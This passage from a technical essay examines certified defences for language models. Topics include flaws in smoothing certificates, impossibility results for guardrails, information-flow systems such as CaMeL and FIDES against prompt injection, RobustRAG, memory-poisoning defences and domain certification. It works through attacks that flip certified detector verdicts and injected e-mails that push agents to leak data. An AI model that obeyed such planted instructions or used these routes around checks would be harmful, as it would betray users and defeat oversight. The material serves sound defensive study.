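This bound is correct and tighter than the usual one, which sets c to 1. But c depends on which words the attacker edits, which the defender doesn't know in advance. To be safe, the defender has to use the highest value of c over all possible choices of words, or simply 1.

Zeng and colleagues instead replace c with p_A. In their experiment, they picked random positions for the edited words, averaged c over them, and found the result almost identical to p_A. Any model would give this result, because when the positions are random, every copy with k visible words has the same chance of showing an edited one, so the average of c equals p_A exactly. But an attacker will choose the positions where c is highest, and the highest value can't be below the average. Their substitute is therefore either exactly right or too small, in which case it overstates the guarantee.

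Take a message of ten words, of which each copy shows three. Suppose the detector is right whenever the decisive word is visible, which happens in 30% of copies, and right in 60% of the others. Then

p_A = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

RanMASK's test gives 0.72 − 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.504, so the message is certified against one replaced word. But c is 1 for the decisive word. If the attacker replaces that word with one that always misleads the detector when visible, the vote share falls to 0.72 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the verdict changes.

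This substitution can't explain the certificates at 20% masking, because even with a perfect base model, the test value for one replaced word would be only 0.2. A second fault in the printed procedure can explain them. The procedure starts at d = 0, raises d until the test fails, and returns the d at which it failed, so the radius is one word too large. With no edited words, the test requires only a majority, so every correctly classified text with a clear majority gets a radius of at least one.

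The published results fit this reading. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one word at 20% masking for RoBERTa, a dense model. Their test could not have produced that radius without the extra word, so the same impossible radius appeared on a dense model three years before CertMoE.

Both faults affect their main result, a median radius of five words on AG News at 90% masking. For a 44-word news item with four words visible, the strict bound requires a p_A of about 0.89 to certify five replacements. The printed procedure certifies the same radius at about 0.74. Some of these certificates will still be valid, since a good model may exceed 0.89, but the reported median doesn't show how many.

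Other researchers reused the method. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to the same printed steps for their certification. *MaskPure* also substitutes p_A for the constant, and reports a median radius of one word at 10% masking, where nine in ten copies show the edited word. Wang, Gao and colleagues likewise estimate their constants from sampled votes. Their printed procedure selects the largest radius that meets its conditions. That radius should be zero at their masking rate, so their reported certificates can't have come from the conditions as printed. The most likely explanation is an inherited extra word.

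### An inequality that doesn't match its proof

The second case needs no attacks at all. Cheng and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3 to read prompts with missing tokens, keep k of N tokens in each copy. They write P(Z = 0) for the probability that a copy shows none of the R edited tokens, p_A for the winning label's vote share and p_B for its rival's. Their theorem certifies R edits if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P(Z = 0).

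The proof underneath reaches a different condition, the correct one from the keep-k bound:

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2P(Z = 0).

The proof derives an inequality that differs by 1 from the one in the theorem, although the paper presents them as the same. A later proposition uses the correct version, but the algorithm that calculates the radii uses the wrong one.

For example, suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each copy keeps four, and the attacker edits one. Of the 210 possible copies, 84 include the edited token and 126 don't, so P(Z = 0) = 0.6. The printed condition requires a lead above −0.2, which any winner has, but the correct condition requires a lead above 0.8.

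If the detector votes "harmful" on all 84 copies that show the original token and on 63 of the others, "harmful" gets 147 of the 210 votes, or 0.7, against 0.3 for "safe". The prompt meets the printed condition, so it is certified. An attacker then replaces that token with one that makes the detector vote "safe" whenever it is visible. Only the 63 "harmful" votes on copies that hide the token remain, so "harmful" falls to 0.3, "safe" rises to 0.7, and the verdict changes.

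The next table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii each condition could give. The last two columns are for the most favourable case, a very long prompt on which all 100,000 copies agree.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit under the printed condition | Limit under the correct condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
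| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At the recommended 70% setting, the correct condition certifies nothing for any model. The reported medians at 50% and 70% are larger than even the printed condition allows, so the wrong inequality isn't the only problem.

In Cheng and colleagues' main results, the average certified radius at the 70% setting is 14.6 tokens for GCG attacks, 15.2 for TAP and 14.3 for AutoDAN. These differences are another warning sign, because a certificate around the original prompt can't depend on which attack comes later. If they certified the attacked prompts instead, the radii measure how far one could change an attacked prompt without changing its verdict, which is a different guarantee.

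The low attack success rates in the same paper don't depend on the inequality, so they are still evidence that the defence stopped the attacks tested. But the paper doesn't support its claim to have proved robustness at the recommended setting.

### A certificate can protect a wrong answer

Even a sound calculation guarantees only that a verdict stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an attacked input can also receive a certificate. In one of their examples, a classifier gives every input the same label, with a vote share of 0.75, and gets a certificate each time even though it can't tell the inputs apart.

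They conclude that certification may give a deployed system only one piece of information it can reliably act on, which is that a certificate is missing. This is too strong for a developer who computes a certificate for a known harmful prompt before deployment, since that certificate rules out every attack in a defined set. But it is a fair warning to someone who receives a message of unknown origin and takes "certified" to mean "clean".

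Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers by revealing where a search would be useless, so they want access limited to trusted people. They acknowledge the counterargument that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other safeguards.

### From the theorem to the running system

A certificate may not cover the edits that an attacker makes. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who can make insertions and deletions, but their proof covers only replacements.

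*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses noise that deletes words, and its radius depends heavily on the kinds of edit the attacker can make. If the noise deletes 90% of the words and a two-class model has a vote share of 0.9 on the received text, the certificate covers four edits of any kind, five if the attacker can only delete words, or 15 if the attacker can only insert them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues also found that TextCRS, whose certificates each cover a single type of edit, has a radius of zero for general edits to any text of more than two words.

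Tokenization can cause the same mismatch even when the attacker adds no words. If a tokenizer treats *sauce* as one token but splits *sauc3* into three, changing one letter adds two tokens and shifts every later token, so a certificate for replaced tokens doesn't cover the change.

The remedy is to add noise to the same units the certificate counts, before the model's tokenizer runs. Huang, Marchant and colleagues count words separated by spaces, so the tokenizer becomes part of the base model. An attacker who writes *thesauce* for *the sauce* has made two edits, one replacement and one deletion, regardless of how the tokenizer splits the result.

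Error probabilities also add up over many certificates. In *RS-Del* (2023), which describes an earlier version of deletion smoothing, the confidence level again applies to each certificate separately. With an error probability α of 0.01, a developer who certifies 10,000 messages should allow for about 100 false certificates. To be 99% confident that all 10,000 are right, the developer needs an α of one in a million. This only about triples the number of unanimous copies needed to show that p_A is at least 0.99, from 459 to 1,375.

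Repeated queries are harder to deal with. A deployed filter draws new noisy copies of a message each time, so an attacker can resend a harmful message until it gets through. A developer can prevent this by using a secret key to generate the noise from the message itself, so that the same message always gets the same verdict. The attacker can still try small variations, so the developer also needs to limit the number of attempts.

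Rounding errors are mostly harmless to certificates that use masking noise, because the certificate treats whatever function the hardware computes as the base model. This holds only if the model's answer on a masked copy doesn't depend on the other copies in its batch. The developer should still round the final bound down, because a bound of exactly 0.5 fails the majority test and a tiny upward error would make it pass.

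Gaussian noise is more prone to error because a computer can store only a finite set of numbers. Some noisy images may be reachable from the original image but not from the attacked one, and the formula for the probability ratio is then wrong for those images. Cullen and colleagues note that researchers in differential privacy, the field from which the first smoothing certificates came, have had to deal with rounding errors and floating-point attacks. They recommend open code that outsiders can audit, and cite OpenDP, a privacy library whose developers check both proofs and code.

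A more basic mistake is to certify one system and run another. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* defines certified robustness as a property of the language model itself, but its procedure certifies the smoothed version. Wang, Gao and colleagues present CertMoE as a tool to use on demand. The rest of the time the model answers normally, so an attacker's message would reach the unsmoothed model, which has no certificate.

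Conversations cause further problems, even if the developer adds noise to every message the detector reads. If the detector reads the whole transcript at once, a radius of two words covers only two replacements in the entire conversation. If it screens each message separately, no certificate covers a harmful request that an attacker has split across several messages.

### A checklist for readers

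- Write down exactly which edits the certificate covers, in what units, and whether insertions count.
- Set the vote share to 1 and calculate the largest possible radius. A larger published figure is wrong.
- Compare the theorem with the last line of its proof, and both with the algorithm. Check whether the algorithm returns the last radius that passes or the first that fails.
- Replace every estimated constant with its worst possible value, unless the authors prove a bound on it.
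- Try to build a counterexample with about ten tokens.
- Find out whether the authors certified the original prompt or an attacked one, and whether the certified verdict was right.
- Look up the error probability and the number of copies, and allow for the number of certificates issued.
- Check that a noisy copy gets the same answer alone and in different batches.
- Make sure that the deployed system is the smoothed one, for every message in a conversation.
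- Attack the system inside the certified radius and recount any success with many fresh copies. If successes remain more often than the stated error probability allows, the certificates are unsound.

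## Can a guarantee cover every input, without smoothing or retraining?

Smoothing certificates and erase-and-check each cover a limited set of changes to one message. An attacker can send something outside that set, so a developer would prefer a guarantee that covers every input. Two results from 2026 are narrower than the general impossibility they seem to show. Some guarantees do hold for every input, but none of them ensures that the model's text is harmless.

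### A limit on rewriting prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Such a wrapper is a function D that turns each prompt x into another prompt D(x). A score f(x) measures how unsafe the model's response to x is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a limit τ. A developer might want D to have three properties:

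- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: after rewriting, every prompt scores below τ.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no D can have all three if f is continuous, some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. (They also need a mild technical condition, that any two prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.)

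The proof is easiest to follow on a line. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. D must leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. That prompt still scores 0.5, which isn't below the limit.

The general proof follows the same steps. The prompts that D leaves unchanged form a closed set that includes all the safe prompts, so it also includes every prompt that the safe prompts approach. In a connected space, at least one of those prompts isn't safe. It scores exactly τ because f is continuous, and D leaves it unchanged because it belongs to the closed set.

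If any of the conditions is missing, a complete defence may exist. On the same line, D could send everything from 0.5 upwards to 0, but it would then be discontinuous. It could also send every prompt to 0, but it would then be useless. If 0 and 1 were the only prompts, D could send 1 to 0.

The theorem proves only that D fails at some prompt that scores exactly τ. On the line, the rule D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and keeps every score at or below 0.5. It counts as incomplete only because completeness requires scores strictly below 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the result is harmless if the model's response at the limit is benign, such as a polite refusal.

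A second theorem shows that some prompts stay above τ, but it applies only where the score rises steeply compared with how fast D can lower it. The experiments give little reason to think that real defences meet this condition. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompt styles and found 66 of the 82 cells unsafe. Their main test used a defence that leaves every prompt unchanged, so all 66 stayed unsafe. They then built one that moves prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls fastest. It left 68 cells unsafe, and the theorem had predicted three of them. When they let a defence move each prompt up to eight grid steps to reach a safe one, no cell stayed unsafe. The theorem doesn't apply to that defence because it isn't continuous.

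Real prompts are discrete strings of tokens, so there are gaps between one prompt and the next. Bhatt and colleagues fill these gaps by fitting a continuous surface through the observed prompts, but the point where D fails may then lie between two real prompts and not correspond to any message that someone could send.

They also prove a version for finite sets, which doesn't need continuity. Suppose D turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s. D leaves s unchanged, so u and s both end up as s. A complete defence that preserves safe prompts must therefore map some different prompts to the same one. This is hardly a weakness, since a filter that turns *Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce* into *Tell me your opening hours* does so on purpose. But it means that any logging or attack detection has to happen before the rewrite.

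Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs of their theorems on continuous wrappers in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so the theorems are correct. But they say the theorems do not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and classifiers with discrete verdicts, output filters, ensembles, human review, adaptive thresholds, or systems that may reject a prompt. The theorems therefore don't apply to most defences in use, including Constitutional Classifiers, erase-and-check and any smoothed detector that blocks what it flags.

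### NIST's argument about finite guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs.

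The argument starts from a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt. A checker accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. For each forbidden prompt x, the argument uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". This statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.

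Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt. The program would need some fixed code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For a large n, the program would be shorter than n bits but still output x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify the statement for any of them.

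This shows that a checker can't verify certain facts about program length. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow, because a guardrail can work without computing the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. For example, a policy that forbids every message containing the word *secret* forbids infinitely many messages, so the theorem applies, but a one-line filter enforces it perfectly. The proof even depends on a short program being able to recognize the forbidden prompts, since the search has to go through them one by one.

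Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited context window, which have finitely many possible prompts. In one of its two cases, the statement the checker fails to verify is a false one, so rejecting it is correct.

Before the proof, Vassilev makes a better argument, which is that natural language is ambiguous, so a developer can't write down exactly which prompts are harmful. *Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks* could be a question about history, an academic question or a request for attack instructions. This is a good reason to doubt that any fixed set of rules will catch everything, but it rests on experience with language and attacks rather than on Gödel's work.

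NIST recommends that defenders constantly use red teams to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuously update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible because the attack studies support it, even if the proof doesn't.

Neither result conflicts with a certificate of limited radius. Even if a proof shows that no two-word replacement gets the sauce message past a detector, the detector may still fail on many other messages. A smoothed detector also has a boundary, where the vote share is close to the decision threshold and the certified radius is zero.

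### Controlling actions instead of text

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to send e-mails or move money. Most of the damage from a prompt injection comes from these calls, and a developer can restrict them with ordinary code even if nobody can control what the model writes. The developer can then prove a guarantee on the assumption that the model obeys every instruction it reads, so the guarantee holds for any text an attacker might plant.

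Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, in 2025. Suppose the restaurant's manager asks an agent to summarize the latest e-mail from the fish supplier and send the summary to the chef, but the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to send the sauce recipe to a rival.

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program: fetch the e-mail, summarize it, send the summary to the chef. This fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives.
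2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the summary, it gives the e-mail to a second model that has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and the people who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the e-mail.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. It might allow an untrusted summary to go to the chef, but refuse to send anything to an address that came from the e-mail.

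The hidden instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends the recipe. The worst outcome is that the chef gets a false summary.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. It requires no model training, but the developer has to rebuild the agent around the interpreter and write the policies.

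### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which security researchers developed for ordinary software decades ago. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same idea. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance, and the system controls what the planner may see and do.

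In FIDES, every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example to let a message contain untrusted text as long as the choice of recipient is trusted.

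Under these rules, an agent that reads an untrusted e-mail could do very little afterwards, because the e-mail might have influenced every later decision. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or to a separate model that has no tools, without seeing its contents. If the planner needs to know whether an e-mail asks for a meeting, the separate model can answer yes or no. A policy may accept that answer as safe enough, because the attacker controls only a single bit.

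Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without the rules, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules, they counted none against either. The variables therefore mainly recover some of the usefulness that the rules take away.

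With GPT-4o, average utility over the four settings fell from 84% to 50%, though Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest. Using o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. CaMeL lost much less utility than FIDES with GPT-4o, but CaMeL's figure comes from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. Some of the loss is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which is what the rules are meant to prevent.

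### What these proofs leave out

The figure of zero successful injections depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo recorded a few successes even with the rules, but Costa and colleagues inspected each one and reclassified it. In some cases, the rules had blocked the call but the benchmark had still counted a success. In others, the rules allowed the action, or the injection had changed the agent's text but not its actions.

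The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the text. An e-mail can still make the second model produce an empty or false summary, and a person who relies on it may then do the damage that the agent couldn't. A stricter policy can require the content of a message to be trusted too, but then the agent could no longer send summaries of outside e-mails.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that no tool call directly carries confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The agent's choices can still reveal confidential information. If it e-mails the accountant only when the restaurant's balance is negative, anyone who can see that it sent an e-mail learns that the balance is negative. To rule this out, the system would have to ban nearly every visible call after the agent had read anything confidential.

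CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted. They protect users from third parties, so they offer no defence against a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text is wrongly labelled as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### When a fixed plan is safe

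An ordinary secrecy property is too strict for many useful agents, because they have to disclose some data to do their job. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a definition that counts only the disclosure an injection adds. It compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and rules, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

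Suppose an assistant sends the manager's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant still counts as secure if an injected instruction makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got it that way. It does not count as secure if the injection makes it send a password reset code, because no e-mail would get the reference agent to send the code.

Dongol's main theorem is that a "fence" makes any fixed plan secure. With a fence, the system withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that secrets and the system's responses don't affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

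Small changes break the guarantee. If the plan disables the Send tool only after the agent has read the e-mail, the model can send private data in between. If the user approves the next message whatever it contains, an injected call can also use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact text prevents this, but the injected call then goes through early only if the private data matches the approved reply, so an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether it matches.

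A fence also prevents the agent from replying to the e-mail it has just read. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every call would be perfectly secure by this definition, so developers have to test usefulness separately. The proofs, which Dongol checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, cover only data leaks, and only for agents whose plan is fixed in advance. They do not cover an injection that makes an agent delete a file without revealing anything.

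A proof about a model of a system also doesn't guarantee that the running code matches the model. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns that developers have tested these systems mainly on fixed collections of attacks, the method that once made the twelve broken defences look strong. The paper tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

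This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template and the experiment didn't include CaMeL or FIDES. Progent has a language model write its rules, and if the model writes a bad rule, the gate will reliably enforce it. To break CaMeL, an attacker would have to find a harmful action that the plan and policy allow, an error in the interpreter, or a side channel such as timing. This looks much harder than fooling a classifier, though nobody has yet tested it thoroughly.

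### Answers that one document can't decide

Controlling a system's actions doesn't protect its answers from attack. Many systems answer a question by retrieving documents, often web pages, and giving them to a language model, so a single malicious page can plant a false answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method that limits such a page's influence.

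RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question from each group alone. In one version, ordinary code then extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps only the frequent ones. The model writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again.

Suppose a system retrieves ten pages about the highest mountain, puts each in its own group, and keeps keywords that occur in at least three of the groups' answers. Six answers contain *Everest*. If an attacker replaces one page, at least five answers still contain it, and a false name that no other page supports occurs in only one. This holds whatever the attacker writes on the page and however long it is. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version that combines the models' probabilities for each next token, which works because no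 group can contribute a probability above 1.

RobustRAG's certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the final answer, whatever the malicious passages contain. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. The ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certificate. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

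Smoothing needs a model that can read damaged text, but here the model reads complete passages, so it doesn't need retraining. The method runs the model once per group and needs more useful passages than malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues used existing models, including GPT-3.5 through its API. They mostly tested one malicious passage in ten, which is reasonable for a search engine that an attacker can't easily fill with fake pages.

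*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to actions such as paying an invoice. A model reads each source separately, and ordinary code compares the values it extracts. If an attacker may control one source, three independent sources are enough to find the right value, because the other two agree. With two sources, the code can pay only when both agree, and otherwise has to ask a person. A detail with a single source, such as an account number, needs a record the attacker can't change, such as a list of approved accounts.

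Pandey and colleagues tested five current models, and a realistic injection fooled four. An unprotected agent then carried out the fraudulent action in most of the attacks, whereas their method never approved an unsafe action. The method assumes that the model reads the honest sources correctly, but the same model reads them all, so one systematic error could corrupt every value.

The main drawback is that independent sources are rare. Pandey and colleagues looked at 70,966 sanctioned people, companies and other entities. Only about 15% appeared on the lists of three or more independent authorities, and about three-quarters depended on a single one. Of 450 software packages, none had three independent records of its origin, because records that seemed separate came from the same provider. In most such cases, an agent that follows these rules will have to stop and ask.

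*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) protects an agent's memory, where notes from one conversation can influence later ones. The system signs each legitimate entry with a secret key, which keeps out anyone who writes to the database directly. A legitimate user can still plant a false entry through an ordinary conversation. To limit this, the system retrieves 20 relevant entries, answers the question five times, each time using a random five of those entries, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are correct or malicious.

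This is Levine and Feizi's method with whole entries in place of pixels. If one of the 20 entries is malicious, a random set of five leaves it out with probability

C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 0.75.

The attacker wins the vote only if the entry appears in at least three of the five sets, which has a probability of 10.4%. This calculation assumes that the model never gives the malicious answer from clean entries. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93% to 100% without the defence. Using random sets lowered performance on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. The defence again required no model training.

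The guarantee weakens quickly with more malicious entries, though. By the same formula, two raise the limit to 40% and three raise it to 68%. Even a single planted entry stays in memory and has another chance to succeed each time someone asks a relevant question.

### Keeping a model on its topic

A developer who runs a single-purpose chatbot may want to prove that no prompt can make it answer questions about something else. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* with a method called VALID, which places no limit on how the attacker may change the prompt.

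VALID uses two language models. The main model, L, reads the prompt x and proposes an answer y. A small guide model, G, which has trained only on text about the permitted topic, computes the probability of y without seeing the prompt. If the answer has N tokens, the system releases it only when

L(y|x) ≤ r^N · G(y),

where r is a ratio that the developer chooses. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times in all, and then refuses. For every possible prompt, the probability that the system outputs y is therefore at most

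T · r^N · G(y).

Each try produces y with probability L(y|x), and the system releases y only if that probability is at most r^N · G(y). Over T tries, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most T · r^N · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

For example, an answer might have 20 tokens, with r = 16 and a single try. If the answer is off topic and G gives each token a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.16²⁰, or about one in eight million billion. If the answer is on topic and G gives each token a probability of 0.2, the bound is 3.2²⁰, which is far above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

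Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model for a chatbot that answers medical questions. They trained a guide with 184 million weights from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and then on some of the main model's answers. The main model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. When they required a bound of one in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in a test set, the score fell to 66.7%, because the system rejected some correct answers. With a bound of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%.

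The bound applies to each answer separately. A forbidden explanation can be worded in countless ways, and if a million versions each had a bound of one in 100,000, the bounds would add up to ten, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues say that nobody can compute the total over all off-topic answers in practice, so they report the highest bound in a finite test set. That maximum doesn't limit the overall chance that the chatbot goes off topic.

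The guide also captures little beyond the style and vocabulary of its topic. It often fails to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID can't stop a medical chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice. Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, a chatbot for tax advice could answer *Once a year* when someone asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, but this would require retraining.
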